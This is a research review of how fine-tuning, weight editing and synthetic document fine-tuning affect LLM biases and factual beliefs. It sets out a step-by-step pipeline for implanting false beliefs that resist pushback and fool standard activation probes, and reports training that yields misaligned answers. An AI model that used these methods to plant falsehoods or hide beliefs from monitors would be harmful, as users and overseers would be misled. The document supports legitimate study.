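In the ambiguous word task, the aligned model represented "black" and "white" much as it did when the prompt said they were colours. The base model's activations fitted the race and colour meanings about equally well. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it represents race, so the model doesn't avoid them when it represents the words only as colours.

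If so, putting race back into the representation should reduce the stereotyped pairings. The researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in layers 5 to 14 worked best, and doing so after layer 18 had little or no effect.

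Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to race, and implicit bias fell to about 42%. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they trained only the early layers. But one example answer says that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Such examples teach the model about discrimination as well as word meaning, so the activation experiment is a better test of the explanation.

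The aligned 8B model gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its answers don't look fair. The study found low explicit but high implicit bias in the 70B model, whereas it ran the patching and both interventions on the 8B model. The same mechanism may operate in both models, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Is a negative association with "black" racial bias?

The Implicit Association Test for race uses photographs of Black and White faces. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* replaced these with the words "black" and "white". This changes what the test measures, because the words don't always refer to people. English has many negative uses of "black", such as "a black mood", and a model could pair "black" with "horrible" because of them without having a similar association with Black people.

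Sun and colleagues' own results suggest this too. When they told the aligned 70B model to treat the words purely as colours, it made the stereotyped pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the instruction. When they used names instead, the figure dropped to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. The model therefore paired names such as DeShawn with the negative word less often than it did names such as Jake.

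Their explanation makes it even harder to call the result racial bias in the ordinary sense, because if the aligned model represents "black" as a colour in this task, the negative association is with the colour. Sun and colleagues deal with this by counting an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a reasonable way to think about harm, since a person who sees a chatbot write "black" next to "guilty" may well be offended, but we can't infer from it how the model would treat a Black defendant.

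The rise to 91.4% is therefore poor evidence that alignment made Llama 3 more prejudiced against Black people. The dialect experiments described earlier are better evidence of racial bias because their cue is how a person writes rather than an ambiguous word. Sun and colleagues do show that alignment can change which meaning of a word a model represents, and that representing race can make a stereotyped answer less likely.

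### Should a fair model represent race at all?

Researchers disagree about what a successful correction would look like inside a model. Tripathy and Buckmann, like Bouchouchi and colleagues, consider a suppressed association a hazard because a different prompt or task could bring it out. For example, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Neutralising the activation directions correlated with race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

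Wang and colleagues built their benchmark on the opposing view, that fair treatment can depend on knowing someone's group. For example, a shop that bans headwear at work may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also point out that a model needs to know that people associate women with shopping to recognise this as a stereotype. Models that scored almost perfectly on two standard fairness tests did much worse on this benchmark.

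Removing the neurons that respond to a person's group can also remove some that keep a model fair. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons whose activity changed when a prompt said, for example, "Muslim" instead of "Christian", then set them to zero in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Bias went down in some cases and up in others. They explain that their selection included neurons that pushed against stereotypes as well as towards them. A developer therefore can't tell from a neuron's sensitivity to religion whether removing it will reduce bias.

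These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can represent a person's race without linking it to a trait such as creditworthiness. To show that a harmful link remains, researchers need to find that it affects answers under conditions people might create. Bouchouchi and colleagues' bedtime stories meet this standard, as does the mortgage prompt that halved approvals without mentioning names, but steering at 40 times the natural difference does not.

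Whether to remove the information also depends on what the model is for. Karvonen and Marks could neutralise race and gender because neither should affect a hiring decision. Sun and colleagues added information about race because their model had to notice that an answer could be racist. The developer of a tool that only screens job applications can reasonably remove the information. But people may use a general assistant to screen applications in one conversation and explain discrimination law in the next, so its developer has to train it to ignore information about race when screening applications and use it when explaining the law.

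## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on corrected facts?

A factual error is an easier target than a social bias because there is a right answer to train on. What training has to do depends on the cause of the error. If the model already holds the fact but fails to give it reliably, training only has to make it do so. If the model lacks the fact, training has to add it. If the model learned something false in pretraining, training has to replace it.

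Most experiments involve drawing out facts a model already knows or adding new ones. People usually take correction to mean replacing a false fact with a true one, but researchers have mostly studied the reverse, by training a model that has a fact right to give a false answer.

### Grading what a model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of adding facts. They developed a grading method called SLiCK to find out which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different random set of four example questions with answers. Each time, they recorded one greedy answer, built by always taking the most probable token, and 16 randomly sampled answers, giving 170 answers per question.

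| SLiCK grade | When the correct answer appears | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | In every greedy answer | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | In some greedy answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only in sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

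The lowest grade, Unknown, covers both facts the model hasn't learned and facts it has learned wrongly. Asked about Benedict, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like guessing. A model that answered Louisiana all 170 times would get the same grade, although it would seem to have learned a false answer. Experiments on Unknown facts therefore mostly test adding new facts, but they also include an uncertain number of cases where fine-tuning replaces a false one.

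### New facts arrive late and damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the Known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned few of the Unknown examples. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the training data, and it did worse on the test the more Unknown facts the data contained.

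A simple equation fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning an Unknown example lowered accuracy by roughly as much as learning a known one raised it. When the data contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

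In the same experiments, training on MaybeKnown facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions stayed above 98%. So fine-tuning can correct an error when the right answer is already among those the model tends to give, which is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. The experiments tested only one model on short answers, but later work has reproduced the damage in several others.

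Experiments on small models trained on invented biographies suggest why adding facts does so much damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the models learned facts about the people in their data, they also started making confident false predictions about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning on a new person therefore starts from a confident wrong guess. Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models had lost much of what they knew about the old ones and learned very little about the new ones, so stopping early would not have helped. Mixing the old biographies back into the data reduced the eventual forgetting but not the initial collapse.

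The attention patterns that look up a name barely changed during this collapse. A tiny network without attention layers behaved much the same way, so the collapse probably comes from the feed-forward layers, where new entries corrupt existing ones.

### A 15-point loss, and a way to avoid most of it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They held back another set of HighlyKnown facts to measure forgetting. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model learned the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left the Unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%.

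To prevent the loss, they used self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = τ² · average of KL(P_teacher ‖ P_θ)

L_task is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the correct answers. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model after one epoch on known facts only, so it has learned the format but none of the new facts. L_distill is a penalty that measures how much the output probabilities of the model being trained differ from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the training batch. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and the temperature τ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

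| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points from the peak. Methods that limit changes to the model's weights instead of its outputs did much worse. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the shift in a model's outputs predicts forgetting better than the change in its weights.

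Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. This method may suit a developer who wants to change a model's format or tone, but it is useless for adding facts. It was also less reliable in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention matrix to get the same protection.

The drop in accuracy depended on how reliably the model could already produce a fact. In the 1.5B model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%, a bigger drop than for HighlyKnown facts. Fine-tuning is most useful for drawing out MaybeKnown facts, so adding new facts in the same run may undo some of that benefit.

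Ordinary instruction data seem to do less harm. After a model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, a difference of about six questions on a test of only 229. With self-distillation, it rose to 85.2% instead. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a larger drop of 7.4 points, measured from the best score at any point in any of the runs.

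Self-distillation makes errors harder to replace because the teacher makes the same errors. Suppose the teacher gives a false one-token answer a probability of almost 100%, and the true answer is the only alternative. With the settings above, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the true answer a probability of about 63% and the false one about 37%. A test based only on the most probable answer would count this as a full correction, but a user who got sampled answers would still see the old error more than a third of the time. A developer could leave known errors out of the penalty, or lower λ for them. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model never got right, but they didn't separate firm errors from guesses.

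### Similar entities interfere with each other

Kaplan and colleagues next asked why teaching a model new facts makes it less accurate on old ones. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after it learned a million with random identifiers.

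They then invented 10,000 places of each of four kinds, with names ranging from random to realistic. Similarity here is the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of the invented names and its representations of real cities.

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
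| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores each fact as a link between a key k, its representation of the entity, and an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old entity by roughly:

Δscore(y) = η · a(y) · (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate and a(y) is how strongly the new fact pushes towards y. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, to the extent that their keys overlap. A random identifier pushes equally strongly, but its key overlaps little with Milan's.

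These results are evidence against the idea that the model runs out of capacity, since a million random identifiers should have used it up too. They are weaker evidence against Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that the model learns to answer without knowledge, because that habit might also spread more readily between similar names. Measurements inside the model favour interference, though. Its representations of known places drifted by about 11% when it learned places with name-like labels, but by only about 5% with random identifiers or self-distillation.

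Attention may also play a role. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that training on new facts weakened a model's attention to the person's name in a question, and that errors rose as this attention fell. The evidence is partly correlational, and the finding seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns in Zucchet and colleagues' much smaller models.

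In these experiments, accuracy fell most when every example of one kind of fact, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model, even if there were few of them. Keeping some known examples of the same kind in the data made the decline much more gradual, and adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the accuracy. A developer who fine-tunes on a list of corrections should therefore probably include similar facts that the model already gets right.

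### Replacing a fact does more damage than adding one

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared adding new facts to a model with replacing existing ones. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the later facts were about invented entities, the models kept most of what they had learned. When the later facts contradicted existing ones, the models lost much of it, including facts unrelated to the contradiction. With full fine-tuning, contradictory facts also took twice as many epochs to learn as non-contradictory ones.

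Clemente and colleagues contrast this with how people responded when Pluto was reclassified. People remembered that Pluto used to count as a planet and no longer does, instead of erasing the old fact. A model trained only on the new fact doesn't get that context.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied fact replacement in newer models of 2 to 31 billion parameters. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They used LoRA to train the models on false replacements, such as Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France. Each replacement used 150 question-and-answer pairs about the false fact and 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They measured damage by the flip rate, the share of other facts that the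 model had right before the update and wrong after it.

Across all the facts tested, flip rates ranged from 21% for Gemma 4 31B to 52% for Qwen3.5 9B. Errors still appeared five links away from the replaced fact. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5 9B, 94% of facts one link away flipped, as did 75% of facts five links away.

A decline that shallow looks more like general damage than a ripple. Zhang and colleagues checked for general damage with 50 unrelated questions. They also trained Qwen3.5 9B on 100 false facts at once, taken from the public CounterFact dataset, and tested it on facts that shared no entities with them. The model's answers flipped on about 90% of those facts. In a similar test of Gemma 4 31B, with false facts from another dataset, only 9% flipped. The outcome evidently depends a lot on the model and the data, so none of these rates can be taken as the normal amount of damage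 from correcting a fact.

The damage was greatest for popular facts, meaning those whose answer is also the answer to many other facts in the graph. This is surprising, since models usually have more trouble with rare facts. It may be because a model can get a popular answer right by guessing. If it answers "United States" whenever it is unsure, some of its correct answers will be weakly held, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models lose weakly held facts more easily. Zhang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model answered it correctly before the update, which wouldn't filter out lucky guesses.

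Penalising changes to the model's outputs on 100 popular facts lowered Qwen3.5 9B's average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%. Applying the penalty to 100 rare facts instead lowered it to 71.6%. Much of the reduction therefore came from having a penalty, whether the facts it covered were popular or rare.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the similarity of names and the amount of damage. This need not contradict the Bergadena experiment, because Zhang and colleagues compared spellings, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured overlap in the model's representations. A model may represent France and Germany in similar ways even though their names share few letters.

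### Would true corrections do less damage?

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, argue that tests exaggerate how badly updates fail if the new fact contradicts much of what the model has learned. In their example, an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. If a user then asks who is likely to win the European football championship, the edit conflicts with what the model has learned about British teams. After being fine-tuned on edits to facts like this, which are connected to many others, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

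The objection is reasonable, because a true correction should usually fit with the other things a model has learned. A model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital has probably also learned that the Australian parliament is in Canberra. Popular myths may be harder to correct, since web pages often include stories that support the false claim.

Zheng and colleagues' alternative is ParallelEvents, a benchmark of invented but plausible events between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon that hits Japan and causes floods in Okinawa. Nothing in the model's training data contradicts them. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning on 542 of these facts, either with LoRA or in a single layer, models averaged only 12% on questions about them, so conflict with existing knowledge can't be the only reason that fine-tuning fails.

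The paper's own method, SYNAPSE, did much better, with 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for Gemma 3 4B. It first trains the model on generated news articles about the events. This resembles synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true. Researchers judge that technique by belief depth. SYNAPSE then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour correct, reasoned answers over outdated answers, made-up answers and needless refusals. Half of the preference data is general material, included to protect the model's other abilities. Llama's score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 33.0% to 31.1% with this material and to 26.8% without it.

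SYNAPSE also worked fairly well on contradictory edits. After training on 100 of them, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 77% of new questions about their consequences. It got 52% right on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, close to the 54% it scored without training on the edits. When the training data left out examples of unchanged facts, its score on these questions fell to 10%. The design of the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the new facts are plausible.

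Still, facts about future events mostly add to what a model knows rather than correct it. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model to correct a large set of errors it had firmly learned in pretraining, then measured what else changed. We might expect such corrections to do less harm than teaching a model that France has a different capital, but that is an inference.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

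A developer can also reduce errors without supplying the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were Unknown and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model fine-tuned on this dataset answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model fine-tuned on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right.

| Out of 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
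|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" to Unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave 35 fewer wrong answers but also 7 fewer right ones. Longer training didn't lower its accuracy on the questions it answered, whereas the accuracy of the model trained on the true answers fell to 38.8%. However, the first model had only learned to stop guessing and had learned nothing about where Benedict is.

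Reinforcement learning can reward the same behaviour. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining (τ is now a confidence threshold and not a temperature). If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is:

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above the threshold τ. When τ is 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 points and a mistake subtracts 0.85. If mistakes and abstentions receive the same score, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

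Reinforcement learning with this reward brought no consistent gains for Qwen3 14B, though each training run used only 504 questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports better results from moderate rewards for "I don't know", which significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. However, when they used the selector on another question set, NQ-Open, without retraining it, it scored worse than refusing every question would have.

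Training a model on new facts can make it worse at abstaining when a question is unanswerable. After Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on their invented events, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 81% to 69%, even though 40% of the preference pairs about the events rewarded abstention. Adding general preference data raised the share to 83%, but with the same mixture Olmo 3 7B fell from 77% to 66%.

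Abstention works better for gaps in a model's knowledge than for misconceptions. A model can learn to decline when its answers vary from one attempt to the next, as they did for Benedict. But if web text repeats a myth often enough, the model may give the same false answer every time with high confidence, and a rule of answering when confident won't prevent that.

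## Can a model be made to believe a correction and not merely repeat it?

If a model gives the same false answer every time, a developer has to replace the answer rather than make the model more cautious. Besides fine-tuning the model on questions and answers, the developer can edit the weights that produce the answer or train the model on thousands of documents in which the new claim is true. Slocum and colleagues compared these last two methods with prompting, using the first three tests of depth described earlier. They implanted falsehoods rather than correcting real errors, so their results show how deep an edit can go, but applying them to corrections requires a further argument.

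### Editing one fact in the weights

ROME, published in 2022, set the pattern for later methods of direct editing, including AlphaEdit, the one that Slocum and colleagues tested. These methods treat a feed-forward matrix W as the key-value store described earlier. The model computes a key k for a subject, such as cake baking, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk that leads to the answer "350°F". The editing method first picks a layer, usually by causal tracing. It then finds a value v* that would make the model answer "450°F", and changes the matrix so that k produces v*. The smallest change that does this is:

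Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Adding Δ to W also shifts the value for any other key k′ that overlaps with k, by (v* − Wk)(k · k′)/(k · k). Kaplan and colleagues found the same kind of interference between similar place names. ROME limits it by choosing the update that disturbs a large sample of other keys least on average. AlphaEdit is stricter and changes the matrix only along directions that the keys of other facts hardly use, which Slocum and colleagues identified from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia. If P is the projection onto those directions, the update for a single fact becomes:

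Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

Suppose the key for the cake fact is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for some other fact is (1, 0). The smallest update that changes the cake fact's value also moves the other fact's value by 60% as much. AlphaEdit uses only the second coordinate, where the other key is zero, so it changes the cake fact in full and leaves the other fact the same.

That precision may also be a weakness. A question about a bakery's running costs could lead the model to oven temperatures through a different key, which the method is designed to leave alone.

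Slocum and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises with facts more complicated than the name of a capital city. AlphaEdit takes its key from the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about the words before it. If the training sentence is long, the edit attaches to that particular sequence of words. If the sentence is short, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", the model can't connect it to the right amendment. They tried generating many more rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently help.

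Earlier work had found that direct edits hold up badly in conversation. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that edited models sometimes reverted to the original fact, and 78% of the sampled dialogues contained obvious fabrications. One model's output included the claim that the United Kingdom borders China. In 16% of the samples, the output described something real as fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by someone else.

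### Training on a world where the claim is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) goes back to the way models learn facts in the first place, by predicting text. Slocum and colleagues used these steps for each claim:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, then write them.
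3. Have the model criticise and revise each document so that it agrees with the description and supports the claim clearly.
4. Put a short marker at the start of each document, leave the marker out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune an assistant on the mixture with the pretraining loss.

They trained LoRA adapters on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages per claim. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim required about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same kind of pipeline, gets variety by starting with 11 key facts and generating 75 document types for each fact and 40 document ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas.

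### Twenty-four false claims

Most of the experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The claims fell into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | 5 | President Trump's tariffs of April 2025 never took effect |
| Event before the data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
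| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The later events are a weak test of correction because the model had no earlier belief to give up, and the false version often seemed plausible to it before any training. The Kansas amendment is a better test because voters rejected it and the model's training data included that result. The cake claim counts as egregious. Besides the oven temperature, the documents recommended frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

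For the prompting condition, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, making them as persuasive as it could, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

### From the recipe to the maintenance budget

Slocum and colleagues also asked for a web page with a sample recipe and safety rules for a commercial kitchen, in addition to the smart-oven code and maintenance budget mentioned earlier. The budget requires several steps of reasoning because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

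Both prompting and SDF passed this test for most claims. The SDF result is more impressive because a prompted model has the claim in its prompt, whereas the SDF model was trained only on documents and then had to write code or plan a budget. The SDF model also gave answers consistent with the implanted claim in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only in English. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. They might pick up one detail or consequence of a claim but not the rest.

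Prompting failed when the researchers challenged the model. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the prompted model often went back to the truth, while belief in the SDF model fell only slightly. One SDF model still reported that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In the four-turn debates, SDF models often argued back, citing details from their synthetic documents. (Training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists makes prompting work better, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that those beliefs also give way under repeated push-back.)

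More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while checking for contradictions. Its position changed partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice to use 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

SDF had clear limits with egregious claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So whether the model believed the law depended on the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that this kind of inconsistency is probably related more to the content of a belief than to how the model acquired it.

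The SDF models' belief in the implanted claims also dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But a search result supporting the falsehood changed the original model's beliefs to a similar degree, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. In this respect, the implanted claims behaved much like ordinary knowledge. A developer could therefore correct a myth thoroughly and still see the model repeat it after reading a web page that presents it as fact.

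### Variety matters more than authority

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when they asked the model about the claim directly, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to use the claim in another task. This is probably the most useful result for anyone correcting a model, because a developer who tested only direct questions would see little difference between the two datasets.

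The result is consistent with the letter-counting experiments described earlier, in which a model changed its underlying computation only when the data offered no shortcut. A model can fit 40,000 paraphrases of a passage by learning that one passage, but this shortcut works less well when the data consists of recipes, equipment manuals and news reports.

Changing the apparent authority of the documents, by replacing invented experts with real and respected ones or by removing all names, had no strong effect on belief. The number of documents did matter. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write comments telling reviewers to ignore the code below. With the same number of training steps, belief in this claim was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents but 50% after training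 on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

How plausible a claim seemed to the original model was a good predictor of success. To measure this, the researchers gave that model a choice between the true and false versions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most of the tests.

### Why two kinds of probe disagreed

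The third test of depth examines activations, and its result depended on how the researchers built the probe. They trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a given name belongs to a company or a plant, and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious class, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false.

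The standard probe also classified these claims as true in prompted models, even though those models abandoned them under pressure. A standard probe can therefore classify a claim as true when the model's belief in it is shallow.

For a stricter test, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added to the test 20 subjects on which the model had no extra training. They trained an "adversarial" probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most implanted falsehoods as false, but it failed on all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about events shortly before that.

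Both results can be right. Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have two coordinates, one for whether a statement is true and one for how surprising it is.

| Statement | Truth | Surprise | Truth minus surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, false | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Implanted, false | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A standard probe is trained only on ordinary statements. Surprise doesn't vary among them, so the probe learns to use truth alone and classifies the implanted claim as true. An adversarial probe's training data includes implanted falsehoods, so the probe can learn to separate them from true statements by subtracting surprise.

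Something like this may have happened in the real model. When Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial probe's direction down into simpler features, some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that. The 20 true implants were meant to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic training, but they can't rule out every difference in style. If the adversarial probe fails to detect an implanted claim, that is good evidence of a deep change. If it does detect the claim, the result is harder to interpret, because a model could represent a claim as unusual and still rely on it.

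### Traces of narrow training

SDF has a side effect that a developer would notice in use. If every document in the training data is about cakes, the model starts to bring up cakes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied this in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained with SDF. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

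δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a small model trained on the false baking advice, the words most closely associated with δ included "culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cake baking. An AI agent that could see such results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 attempts at questioning them.

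Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting, since a model can lower its loss on documents that are all about baking by favouring baking at every token. To check, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the synthetic documents got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, which suggests that the bias towards baking had been making them worse.

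Mixing in ordinary text reduces the problem, because a constant bias towards one subject no longer helps the model predict its training text. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the smaller amount removed the traces but also weakened the model's belief in the implanted claims. Belief weakened much less in the other two models.

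The marker in step 4 of the SDF procedure serves the same purpose. The marker always comes before a synthetic document, so the model can learn to raise the subject only when the marker is present, while still learning from the rest of the text. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked better than adding web pages alone. In their tests, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, so a correction made during broad post-training may not need such measures.

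### The cost of stating what the model doesn't believe

A correction that changes a model's answer but not its belief can affect behaviour unrelated to the fact, as Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

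They then asked unrelated open-ended questions and had automated graders count the misaligned answers. Training on the mildest maths errors led to 4% misaligned answers, while training on the worst led to over 60%, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model disbelieved the training answers more strongly. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers to open questions but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

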